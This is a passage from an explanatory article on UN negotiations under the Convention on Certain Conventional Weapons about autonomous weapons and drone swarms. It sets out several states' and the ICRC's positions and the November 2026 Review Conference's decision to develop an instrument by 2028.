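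States did agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." A swarm that can choose its own targets should therefore count as autonomous even when its operator chooses them. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, the classification can change with the orders. But the chair also treated a "specific group of targets", such as a formation the attackers have picked out, differently from a general class of targets. It isn't obvious how the chair's two explanations apply together to a swarm that could hunt any tank but has orders to attack one particular column.

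### What each side wants

The same preparatory meeting heard most of the governments that will decide what happens next.

Russia said that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian benefits. Russia accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose its form. That would make the principle hard to enforce, since a state accused of having too little control could reply that it had chosen a different kind.

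Turkey joined the consensus but opposes using the experts' work as a basis for a binding instrument or as a step towards one. It doesn't accept that "control and human judgment" requires constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I and said that the duties in the report apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

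The United States praised the new description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgement. It wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The timing of new reviews is important for swarms, because adding one armed robot to an approved survey team can change what the whole team does.

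Washington and Moscow agreed on some points, but on 3 September they disagreed about a phrase saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". Russia wanted to restore it, while the United States objected that some rules, such as those on mines, do depend on the technology. The American objection is legally correct, but it doesn't help explain the deletion of "reliable".

China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and find a way forward with "broad support", drawing on legal, military and technical expertise. In their statements, neither country called for a binding treaty or ruled one out.

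Austria's delegate described the report's ambition as "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing, and called for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

The ICRC also wants a binding treaty, with two rules that were missing even from the July draft. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. This rule would have prohibited D, whatever its error rate.

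The ICRC's second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The status of other objects can change, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A swarm increases the risk of attacking the bus after that change, because one drone may identify it correctly and then crash, and the soldiers may get off before another drone takes over the target. A tank remains a military object during the handover, though its crew may still surrender.

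### Two more years

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. It gave the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article also cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

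Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that states reached little agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The experts' task has advanced from formulating elements of an instrument to developing the instrument itself. But they still need consensus, and the conference postponed the question on which consensus is least likely.

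Support for binding rules is broad. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure from midway through the November conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC statement that Anews quotes. The counts cover slightly different proposals, but each shows a majority that cannot act within the CCW because of its consensus rule.

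The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against leaving the convention, because it brings together states with different security interests. India similarly argued for staying because the major military powers take part. However, staying also lets those powers delete a rule on the last evening of talks. A stricter treaty without them wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build large swarms. It might still be worth having, since it would bind its own members and could make buyers and manufacturers more cautious.

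### What binds states now

The September report doesn't create new legal duties. Panama, which wants a treaty, and Turkey, which doesn't, both said so. Existing IHL still governs every attack by a swarm, and states remain bound by the weapons treaties they have joined. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that can't be used in compliance with IHL. There is no special rule on autonomous weapons for the army at the depot to break, but it could still be responsible under IHL for failing to take precautions.

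The agreed principles also appear to include no rule for groups of machines as such. The December draft had none, and the chair mentioned none when he summarised the final report. The experts could fill much of this gap with one sentence that treats all machines sharing tasks in an armed mission as a single weapon system. The limit on engagements would then apply to the whole group, and an order to stop would have to stop every machine in it. Adding a robot or changing the bidding software could require a new legal review. Armies would probably object that this makes an unarmed survey robot part of a weapon, but at the depot the survey robots' new assignment took D into the hall.
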